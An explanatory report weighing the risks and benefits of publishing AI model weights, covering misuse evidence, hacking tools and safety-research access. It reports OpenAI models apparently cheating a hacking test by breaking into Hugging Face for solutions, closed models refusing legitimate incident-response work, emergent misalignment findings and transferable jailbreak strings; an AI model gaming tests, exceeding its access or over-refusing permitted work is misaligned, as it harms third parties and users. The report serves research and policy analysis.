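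| OpenAI's decision | What Cottier estimated | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not publish the training code | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Did not publish the training code | Delay to OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Did not publish the dataset | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B from lack of data and tools to process it | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Published the hyperparameters | Saving in the computing cost of a copy | 8% | 1% to 20% |
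| Published the hyperparameters | Time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Made GPT-3 and its results public | Time saved on Google's and DeepMind's work on larger models | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much to change the weights at each step. A bad choice can ruin an expensive run, so developers usually test several settings on smaller models first.

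To reach the figure of 8 per cent, for example, Cottier started with his own hunch that the search for good settings takes 35 per cent of the total computing. A researcher at an industry laboratory told him it was perhaps 10 per cent. Cottier gave the researcher's estimate three times the weight of his own, which produced an average of about 16 per cent, or (3 × 10 + 35) / 4. He then halved it, because developers could have borrowed settings from other published models if OpenAI had kept its settings secret.

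For the training code, he started from EleutherAI's experience of working on its own code for more than a year, mostly with part-time contributors. Meta's log of the OPT project covers only about 11 weeks, and Meta had more experienced engineers, so he thought OpenAI's code would have saved Meta less time.

These are one careful person's guesses, and some of the ranges are very wide. Still, he thought that published methods and the news that GPT-3 worked so well did more to spread the capability than the weights other developers later published. By the time OPT-175B came out, Google and DeepMind already had better models and could learn little from it. He was 90 per cent confident that training code published a year or more late would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month. This gives some support to EleutherAI's claim that OpenAI did most of the damage by publishing its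 paper.

But Cottier was mainly estimating how soon other organisations could build models, and a fraudster only wants to use one. The weights in his cases were also two years behind GPT-3. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights with its paper, anyone with suitable machines could have used the model 26 months before BLOOM, and none of his cases shows what would have followed.

### Mythos Preview and the unrepaired flaws

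Withholding a model that is good at hacking gives defenders time to find and repair flaws in their software, whereas they had no clear idea what to do with the time gained by withholding GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic acknowledged that people could not check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but only 97 had confirmed repairs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations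 in June. It also said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to repairing them.

Maintainers had confirmed those 97 repairs in about six weeks. At that pace they would need nearly two more years for the rest, and open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only about half a year. The pace may well rise, because many of the reports were new and repairs take time to test. The count also leaves out whatever the partners fixed in their own products. But the delay has no benefit for flaws that are still open when attackers get a model as good as Mythos Preview.

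In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) was glad the project was finding flaws but thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a description of an unpatched flaw, but it is harder to see why Anthropic could not publish fuller statistics.

Schneier also denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, restricting it gained almost no time, because attackers could have used another model. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, which is evidence against his claim. But Epoch's figure comes from benchmarks, and Schneier was talking about flaws in real software, so it does not prove him wrong.

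### Have open-weight models caught up?

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities. Little is public about what those testers have done, so there is no count of repairs to compare with Glasswing's.

By November an open-weight model had come close to OpenAI's restricted tools in one set of tests. The testing company Vals had models attack imitation company networks. In one test the model had to get in through a public website, and in the other it had to break into one company to reach another. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed an average of 81 per cent of the tasks, and DeepSeek's model 73 per cent. (The report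 does not explain how Daybreak is related to Astra.) An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model, GPT-6-Sol. The head of Vals thought that DeepSeek's price would attract defenders as well as attackers, and that limits on closed models might work less well than their developers expected.

The eight-point gap is small, but it comes from two tests on simulated networks. Kimi K3 was much further behind in the government tests on real flaws in Chrome. Epoch AI's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 about level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Open-weight models seem to have nearly caught up at attacking simulated networks, but probably not at attacking well-maintained software, which matters more for Glasswing.

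It is too early to say whether the delay prevented any attacks. Nobody knows which of the repaired flaws a criminal would otherwise have found, and closed and open models have both kept improving. Once an open-weight model can find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, researchers may get a better test by comparing attacks on projects that had made their repairs by then with attacks on those that had not. The comparison would still be rough, because maintainers who repair flaws quickly probably look after their software better in other ways.

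## Whether release adds to the harm

Withholding a model prevents harm only if publishing it would have caused some. Leahy thought publishing a GPT-3-type model would cause very little, because propagandists already had cheaper options. His claim is about the marginal risk of the release, which is the difference in harm between a situation where the model's weights are public and one where they aren't.

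Counting cases of misuse can overstate the harm that release adds. Suppose criminals use a new open-weight model in 300 frauds in a year. If they would have committed 280 of those anyway, with a closed model or a human writer, the release added 20 frauds. Investigators can count the frauds that involved the model, but they have to estimate how many would have happened without it.

### Six questions about a propaganda campaign

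*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security to make such estimates. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host open weights. The table applies the method's six steps to a state-backed office that wants to sway opinion in a neighbouring country.

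| Step | What the analyst asks | The propaganda campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Paid staff post millions of comments under false names |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A great deal, since several governments have done it for years |
| Existing defences | What stops it now? | Platforms look for networks of fake accounts and remove them |
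| Marginal risk | What do open weights add to the tools people already have? | Cheaper text, and no provider watching the requests |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders counter the addition? | Partly, because platforms can act against fake accounts whoever wrote the posts |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong? | That accounts and attention, more than text, limit the campaign |

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

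The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the release with. If there were no other language models, open weights might add a lot of harm. If anyone can already pay for a closed model, open weights add only the harmful uses that its developer would have refused or noticed, and users can sometimes get around those refusals. The method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

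### The price of a post

Leahy's comparison with troll farms was about the price of text. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses news reports about Russian operations to estimate that price. The reports suggested that workers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts in that time, which gives an average of about 44 cents a post. In 2023, GPT-4 could write a post of similar length for about a quarter of a cent. Musser assumed that running an open model could cost a propagandist up to ten times as much, which is still under 3 cents a post.

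A propagandist would usually want somebody to check the posts. Suppose that checking a draft is α times as fast as writing a post, that the computing costs c per draft, and that a share p of the drafts is good enough to use. Each usable post then costs

(w/(αL) + c) / p.

If a post costs 44 cents to write manually, and α = 5, c = 1 cent and p = 0.75, producing it with a model costs about 13 cents, so ten million posts would cost $1.3 million instead of $4.4 million. Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of plausible values. On average, using a model saved money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable.

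Leahy may therefore have been right in early 2021, if the models he had in mind wrote usable posts less than a quarter of the time. Musser did not measure this rate for any real model, but GPT-4 could almost certainly exceed a quarter with short comments. Leahy's claim about price was probably out of date within about two years.

But the saving is modest for a government. Musser estimated from Twitter's data releases that campaigns linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021. At the prices above, a campaign of that size would save a little over $5 million. The Saudi-linked campaign would probably have saved less, because many of its tweets were Quran verses posted automatically.

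Text is also only part of the expense. Musser notes that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts, and Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than content. If accounts and distribution cost $1 a post (an invented figure), the model would cut the full cost from $1.44 to $1.13, a saving of 22 per cent, compared with 70 per cent on the text alone.

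Open weights also let a propagandist avoid monitoring. A closed developer can ban an account that it catches, and Musser estimated that getting back in costs about $7 of a worker's time. Good monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign if the only alternative were writing by hand, but less than $250,000 if the propagandist could download a model 90 per cent as reliable.

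This is because the closed model saves so little money. Producing and checking a draft costs about 10 cents, so a model that is 11 per cent more reliable than its rival saves about 1 cent per draft. A ban that costs the propagandist $7 once every 600 drafts or so would cancel that saving, and the propagandist would switch to the rival.

Musser also found that even states running many large propaganda campaigns a year would probably not save money by training their own model for them. This weakens EleutherAI's argument that well-funded bad actors would get the technology anyway. A state that can afford to train a model may decide that propaganda doesn't justify the expense, and would then depend on models that others publish or sell.

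### From posting to persuading

Generating text at low cost achieves little if the text doesn't change anyone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which humans and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people in typed conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

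| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a propagandist would lose little persuasive power by ignoring the truth.

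In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

These results suggest that troll farms are an expensive way to argue with people one at a time. Six replies of 294 words come to roughly 2,400 tokens, which would cost under 4 cents at Kimi K3's price. Fourteen minutes of a worker's time costs about $1.28 at the middle of Musser's wage range. The comparison is rough, since a worker could hold several conversations at once.

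The experiments used only closed models as AI persuaders (versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini), so they did not directly test open-weight models. But some of those closed models were already available in August 2025, and the best open-weight models have since reached a similar general level of capability, so they can probably persuade people about as well.

The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

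The participants were also paid, whereas a propagandist has to find strangers willing to chat with an unknown account for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues think that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is. Platforms still have some control over reach because they can check accounts. Leahy's conclusion may therefore still hold for much propaganda, but because reaching people is difficult, not because of the price of text.

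Records of real influence operations don't yet settle whether release adds to the harm. Hackenburg and colleagues write that covert operations now reportedly use AI to talk with members of the public, citing a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse among other sources. Anthropic can monitor Claude, a closed model, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model in the same way, so documented cases will tend to involve closed models even if most propagandists prefer open ones.

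*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of open weights can also remove the hidden labels that some developers put in AI-generated text and images, which makes a campaign harder to trace. The paper deserves some credence here because Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped to write it.

### Sexual images of real people

Sexual deepfakes are the hardest case for the view that release adds little harm. People had made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a Telegram bot using older machine-learning methods had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, according to the deepfake-monitoring company Sensity. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open image models added considerable risk beyond that of these earlier tools.

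Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with filters against sexual images, but users easily bypassed them. Users could also fine-tune the model to depict a particular person. Once someone shared a fine-tuned version, people with no technical skill could use it, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. A company that offers its image model only as a service can refuse requests for such images, though its filters may also fail.

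The available counts are old but give some sense of scale. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, which found that sites that "undress" people in photographs had tens of millions of unique visitors. Graphika attributed the growth of these services to open models. Kapoor and colleagues also cite Thiel and colleagues, who found that year that less than 1 per cent of the child sexual abuse material on forums dedicated to sharing it was computer-generated. Image models have improved since then, so both figures probably understate the present problem. Kapoor and colleagues worried that AI-generated abuse images could overwhelm the police who investigate them.

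The people who make these images are often individuals targeting somebody they know. They could not train an image model and would not hire a studio, so published weights give them an ability they would otherwise lack. Unlike propagandists, they don't need to reach or persuade a large audience, because a picture passed around one school can do great harm.

The history of image models also counts against EleutherAI's comparison with Photoshop. Society already had Photoshop, and an easier tool still made the abuse much worse. This does not refute the comparison directly, because EleutherAI was writing about text.

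Stability AI's release made the harm happen sooner, even if, as the company might answer, somebody else would soon have published a similar model. Nobody can withdraw the released models, but Kapoor and colleagues think that authorities and websites can act against versions tuned for making such images, and against the images themselves. For example, a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. These measures work less well on anonymous or encrypted channels.

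### Novices in a biology laboratory

Evidence about convincing content is of little use in judging the risk from biological weapons. Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. A model could supply the information and perhaps some coaching, but the person would still have to do the physical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that help improves novices' performance. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent)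 completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent).

Too few people succeeded in either group for this result to show that AI gave no help. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

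The other results best fit a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

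When participants sought help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. People in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

The trial tested only models released in or before August 2025, so it cannot show what newer ones would do. Later models may make fewer errors, and novices may have become better at using them. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. They tested only beginners, so the result does not show how much a trained biologist would gain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

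They did, however, test the models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All the models were closed, but in this respect the trial resembled the use of open weights, whose safeguards a user can remove.

The question seems to be getting harder to answer. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about six months, as they seem to in other fields, some would have reached a similar level by the autumn.

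### What OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI assessed the biological risk of gpt-oss before publishing its weights in August 2025. In a master's thesis summarising the results, Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, scored about the same. The best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

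According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI released it anyway, so it presumably considered the addition small. The scores of R1 and Kimi K2 support that view, since anyone who wanted this kind of help could already have downloaded either model.

The scores may also overstate what a model can do for a beginner. The models in the laboratory trial had done well on written biology tests too, yet they didn't noticeably raise the number of novices who finished the core tasks. A novice may spend a week following a wrong answer that an expert can recognise and follow up with a better question.

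### Hacking, two years later

Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software. Attackers already had programs that searched for flaws automatically, and the researchers knew of no case of criminals successfully using an open model to automate the search. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably tell attackers from defenders, since both ask a model to find flaws in code.

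They listed three assumptions behind this judgement, and later events have weakened two of them.

- **Defenders will keep better access to the best tools.** This still seems true, because Anthropic and OpenAI have limited their strongest hacking tools to selected partners.
- **Defenders will use those tools to improve their security.** Finding flaws has not been enough, since repairs lagged far behind discoveries in the first weeks of Project Glasswing.
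- **The balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve.** Zhang cites an early poll suggesting that a growing number of experts expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

CrowdStrike has now also reported real attacks that used DeepSeek's model. They show that criminals find open weights useful, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without them. The model is cheap and its users can avoid monitoring, so it probably made some attacks easier. The 2024 judgement was reasonable for models like Llama 2, but analysts should not apply it to 2026 models without repeating the analysis.

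### Do the worst 1 per cent do almost all the damage?

EleutherAI's case for release relied partly on its estimate that the worst 1 per cent of actors do over 99 per cent of the damage. A few people often do account for most of a total, but 99 per cent is an extreme figure. A common way to describe lopsided totals is to say that the top fraction q accounts for a share

q^k

of the whole, where a smaller k means that fewer people account for more. In the familiar pattern where 20 per cent of people account for 80 per cent of a total, k is about 0.14, and the top 1 per cent account for 53 per cent. For the top 1 per cent to account for 99 per cent, k would have to be about 0.002.

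Even if EleutherAI's figure is right, it describes total damage, whereas the marginal risk of a release is the extra damage it causes. Suppose that bad actors do 100 units of damage a year, and the worst 1 per cent of them do 99. The worst actors already have good tools, so a release lets them do only 1 per cent more, while the other bad actors do twice as much as before. Each group then adds about one unit, even though the worst actors did nearly all the damage before the release. With the 53 per cent figure, the worst actors would add about half a unit and the others would add 47.

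Damage is also more concentrated for some kinds of harm than for others. It may be very concentrated in biology, where one successful attack could outweigh thousands of failures. With sexual deepfakes, many ordinary people each harm a few victims, so an argument based only on the worst 1 per cent would leave out most of the problem.

A release can also change who is in the worst 1 per cent, because a model may give someone the skill they lacked for a serious attack. Tse and colleagues think this is less likely with the largest open-weight models, because running and tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They expect the added risk from those models to come mainly from people with ample resources. This lends some support to EleutherAI's position for a model as large as Kimi K3, but none for an image model that runs on a laptop.

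### Many small additions

Marginal-risk analysis can miss how risk accumulates when developers publish one model after another. Suppose each release raises the risk of some attack by 5 per cent over the level after the previous release. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was at the start (1.05²⁰).

The assessment of gpt-oss shows how this could happen. The model's biology scores looked less worrying because R1 and Kimi K2 were already public, and the next developer could point to gpt-oss in the same way. Comparing every model with the tools available on one fixed date would show the total increase, but it would also hold the latest developer responsible for what others had already published. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline.

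A developer can reasonably compare its model with existing ones, since withholding it would not remove them. But a government making a rule for all developers has to consider the combined effect of all their releases. Evidence that gpt-oss added little to the harm therefore does not show that open weights in general add little.

The calculation also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by 4 per cent between one release and the next, the net increase is only 0.8 per cent per release, or about 17 per cent after 20 releases. Supporters of open weights argue that the models help defenders keep up. Tse and colleagues point out that a security team can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, without relying on a few closed providers. Hugging Face did this after the attack of July 2026. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which language models extended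 the reach of a bug-finding tool that many open-source projects use.

This is a good reply for software, where the tool that finds a flaw can also help the software's owner fix it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Zhang adds that defenders may hesitate to trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that most need protection.

The reply is weaker for propaganda. A model can help detect machine-written posts, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. The reply is weakest for sexual deepfakes, because a woman whose face appears in a fake image gains nothing from being able to download the model that made it.

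## Who can study safety without the weights

An estimate of the harm a release adds leaves out its benefits, and EleutherAI cared most about the benefit to research. A developer that keeps its weights private largely decides who can study the safety of its models, because its own staff can look inside them and most other scientists cannot. How much this matters depends on the research question. Scientists can study some questions just by sending the model messages, but others require the weights or even the training data.

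### What each kind of research needs

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers about the access they needed and examined how 66 safety papers had used models. The table simplifies their findings.

| Kind of research | A typical question | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Will the model help with a dangerous request? | Queries, sent automatically and in large numbers |
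| Effects of further training | Does training on one task change how the model behaves on others? | Fine-tuning |
| Interpretability | Which internal steps produced this answer? | The internals, to read and to change |
| How abilities form | When did an ability appear, and which texts taught it? | Copies saved during training, and the data |

Researchers can run many tests of behaviour through an ordinary API, and one interviewee thought plenty of easy work remained to be done that way. Such testing can get expensive, though, especially for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the API also reports the probability the model gives to each word, the researcher can use a single query to calculate the chance of one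 exact wording of a harmful answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

Explaining the behaviour is harder, because the researcher often doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Bucknall and Trager describe a writer who blamed a model's odd behaviour on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. After publication, the writer learned from several credible sources that the developer had not used RLHF on that model, so the explanation no longer held.

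An API with fine-tuning may be enough for questions about further training, if the developer permits the training the researcher has in mind. One academic told Bucknall and Trager that the project could not happen without a practical way to fine-tune a model. Open models did not solve this problem, because the largest ones were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune.

Interpretability research needs the most access. In a common experiment, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves the numbers that one component produces. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", but replaces that component's numbers with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component probably carries information about the country. Nobody can do this through an ordinary API. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that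 rigorous safety evaluations should include such methods because they can show why a model behaves as it does.

In 2023, however, immature methods were a bigger obstacle to interpretability than closed weights. Most methods could not yet be used on the largest models, and researchers often worked on toy networks with a single layer. One interviewee was fairly sure that no existing method could support confident claims about safety.

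Published weights are not enough for studying how abilities form. Biderman gives the example of whether a model can work out scientific facts that its training data never states. Answering that requires searching the data, so Kimi K3 is of little use, while a fully open-source model such as OLMo is suitable.

### Who had access to what

Bucknall and Trager also recorded where the researchers behind the 66 papers worked and how they had got access to the models they studied.

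| Researchers | Their own organisation's model | API only | Open model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Firms and universities together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the university papers relied on open models alone. None of the 25 papers on interpretability or the 19 on alignment (getting a model to behave as its users or developers intend) used only an API. The sample favours industry because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. It also dates from April 2023, before most of today's open-weight models existed.

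Ben Cottier guessed in 2022 that open GPT-3-like models would at least double the output of relevant research. The counts allow a rough check. If none of the 22 papers on open models could have been written without them, open models increased the total by half, from 44 papers to 66, and more than doubled the number of university papers, from 8 to 18.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Some of the researchers would have written a different paper, and some of the open models were much smaller than GPT-3. But seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said access often determined whether they could do a project at all, so the papers they wrote instead may have been less useful. Cottier's guess looks plausible for universities but too high for the whole field.

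### Two lines of research on open models

In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of 16 language models made for studying how models learn. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each during training and recorded the exact order of the training data. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues used the models and these records to study memorisation, which matters for privacy and copyright. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it could reproduce the next 32 exactly. Whether a passage came early or late in training made little difference to whether the model memorised it. A developer therefore can't protect private text simply by moving it to a different point in training.

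They also tested whether changing the training data could reduce gender bias. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7 or 21 per cent of the data and retrained the model from a copy saved just before that point. The retrained models showed less bias on standard tests. Someone with only the finished weights could not have run this experiment.

A later line of work began with a closed model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code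 for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the insecure code alone could not explain it.

An API was enough to discover the effect, but not to find out what had changed inside the model. Betley and colleagues had seen a weaker version of it in an open-weight Qwen model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained another Qwen model on bad medical advice, and it gave the same kind of malicious answers to unrelated questions. They averaged the numbers computed inside the model over its malicious answers and over its harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Removing this pattern from the model's calculations got rid of most of the bad behaviour. It also worked on copies trained on other kinds of harmful advice. Researchers outside the large companies could do this work because Alibaba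 had published Qwen's weights.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face had a more urgent need for an open-weight model after the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI says its models were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability and had guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the software that processes such files and let them run their own code. They then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

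Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the log and reconstruct the attack. The closed models, which were Anthropic's Opus and Fable according to Fortune (2026), refused much of the work because it involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The agents worked out the order of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than days.

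A closed developer could fix part of this problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. Hugging Face also mentioned that the attackers' data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems, an advantage that would be harder for a closed developer to match. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they are attacked, but it did not conclude that closed models should have no safeguards.

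This work shows that an open-weight model can be good enough for a serious investigation even when it is less capable than the best closed models. It doesn't show that a university could do the same, because it was emergency security work by a company with plenty of hardware.

### Do the results carry over?

A result from an open model may not apply to a stronger closed one. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees raised the problem of abilities that appear only in large models. One interviewee studied how models handle instructions to let x and y stand for particular words. GPT-4 did this easily, but EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the inner workings of a model that couldn't do the task.

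Open-weight models have since got much closer to closed ones, so this objection is weaker than it was. The difficulty now is partly hardware. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold. Many academics will therefore keep working on smaller models, which lag further behind the frontier than Kimi K3 does.

How well results from open models carry over to closed ones seems to vary with the question. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to search for strings of text that would make those models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only about 2 per cent of the time on Claude 2. The evidence on emergent misalignment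 is more encouraging. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found an internal pattern in GPT-4o that controlled much of the malicious behaviour, as Soligo and colleagues had in Qwen.

OpenAI could check this because it had GPT-4o's weights. Other companies do interpretability research on their own closed models, as Gurnee and colleagues did in July 2026. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model represented Texas internally before it answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer became Sacramento.

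So interpretability research can continue without open weights, and companies may do it on better models than outsiders can get. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, and the company decides what its staff study and which results it publishes.

### Research that makes models stronger

Published weights also help people who want to build more capable models. Biderman credits openly shared research with the algorithms behind ChatGPT and with important improvements in training efficiency. She considers this a benefit, though someone who fears, as Conjecture did, that AI is advancing too fast would see it as a drawback.

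Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Someone who learns how a model does arithmetic may be able to improve it, and a developer can't publish weights for safety researchers alone. The leading companies would probably learn little from a release, as with OPT-175B, so it would mostly accelerate developers trying to catch up.

### A better API for researchers

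Bucknall and Trager hoped to avoid this trade-off with structured access. They proposed that closed developers build a research API for people they trust, with more functions than the commercial one. It would show word probabilities, permit flexible fine-tuning and offer related models of different sizes. Old versions of models would stay available so that others could repeat an experiment. Developers would also tell the most trusted researchers, in confidence, how they had trained a model.

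Interviewees disagreed about whether such an API could support interpretability. One thought researchers could run some experiments without seeing the underlying numbers. Another expected that even those experiments would reveal a great deal about the model's design. Bucknall and Trager mention a possible workaround in which a researcher writes and tests code on a mock-up and the company then runs it on the real model.

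Any such scheme leaves the developer, or someone it appoints, to decide who counts as a researcher. Bucknall and Trager suggested giving the decision to a board independent of the company's own research. The company can also end access when it chooses, whereas researchers can keep using weights they have downloaded. Biderman mentions academics who helped Google build a mathematical model called Baldur and lost access to it when the project finished.

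### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that month.

These embedded evaluators can study things that published weights would not reveal. They may see training records, internal tests and monitoring systems, and talk to the people who built them. An outsider trying to find out whether a company's training rewards a model for deceiving people needs this sort of evidence much more than the weights. The terms of access vary a good deal, as these four arrangements show.

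| Evaluator and company | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
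| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Its own report, subject to redactions and with no results on internal-only models |

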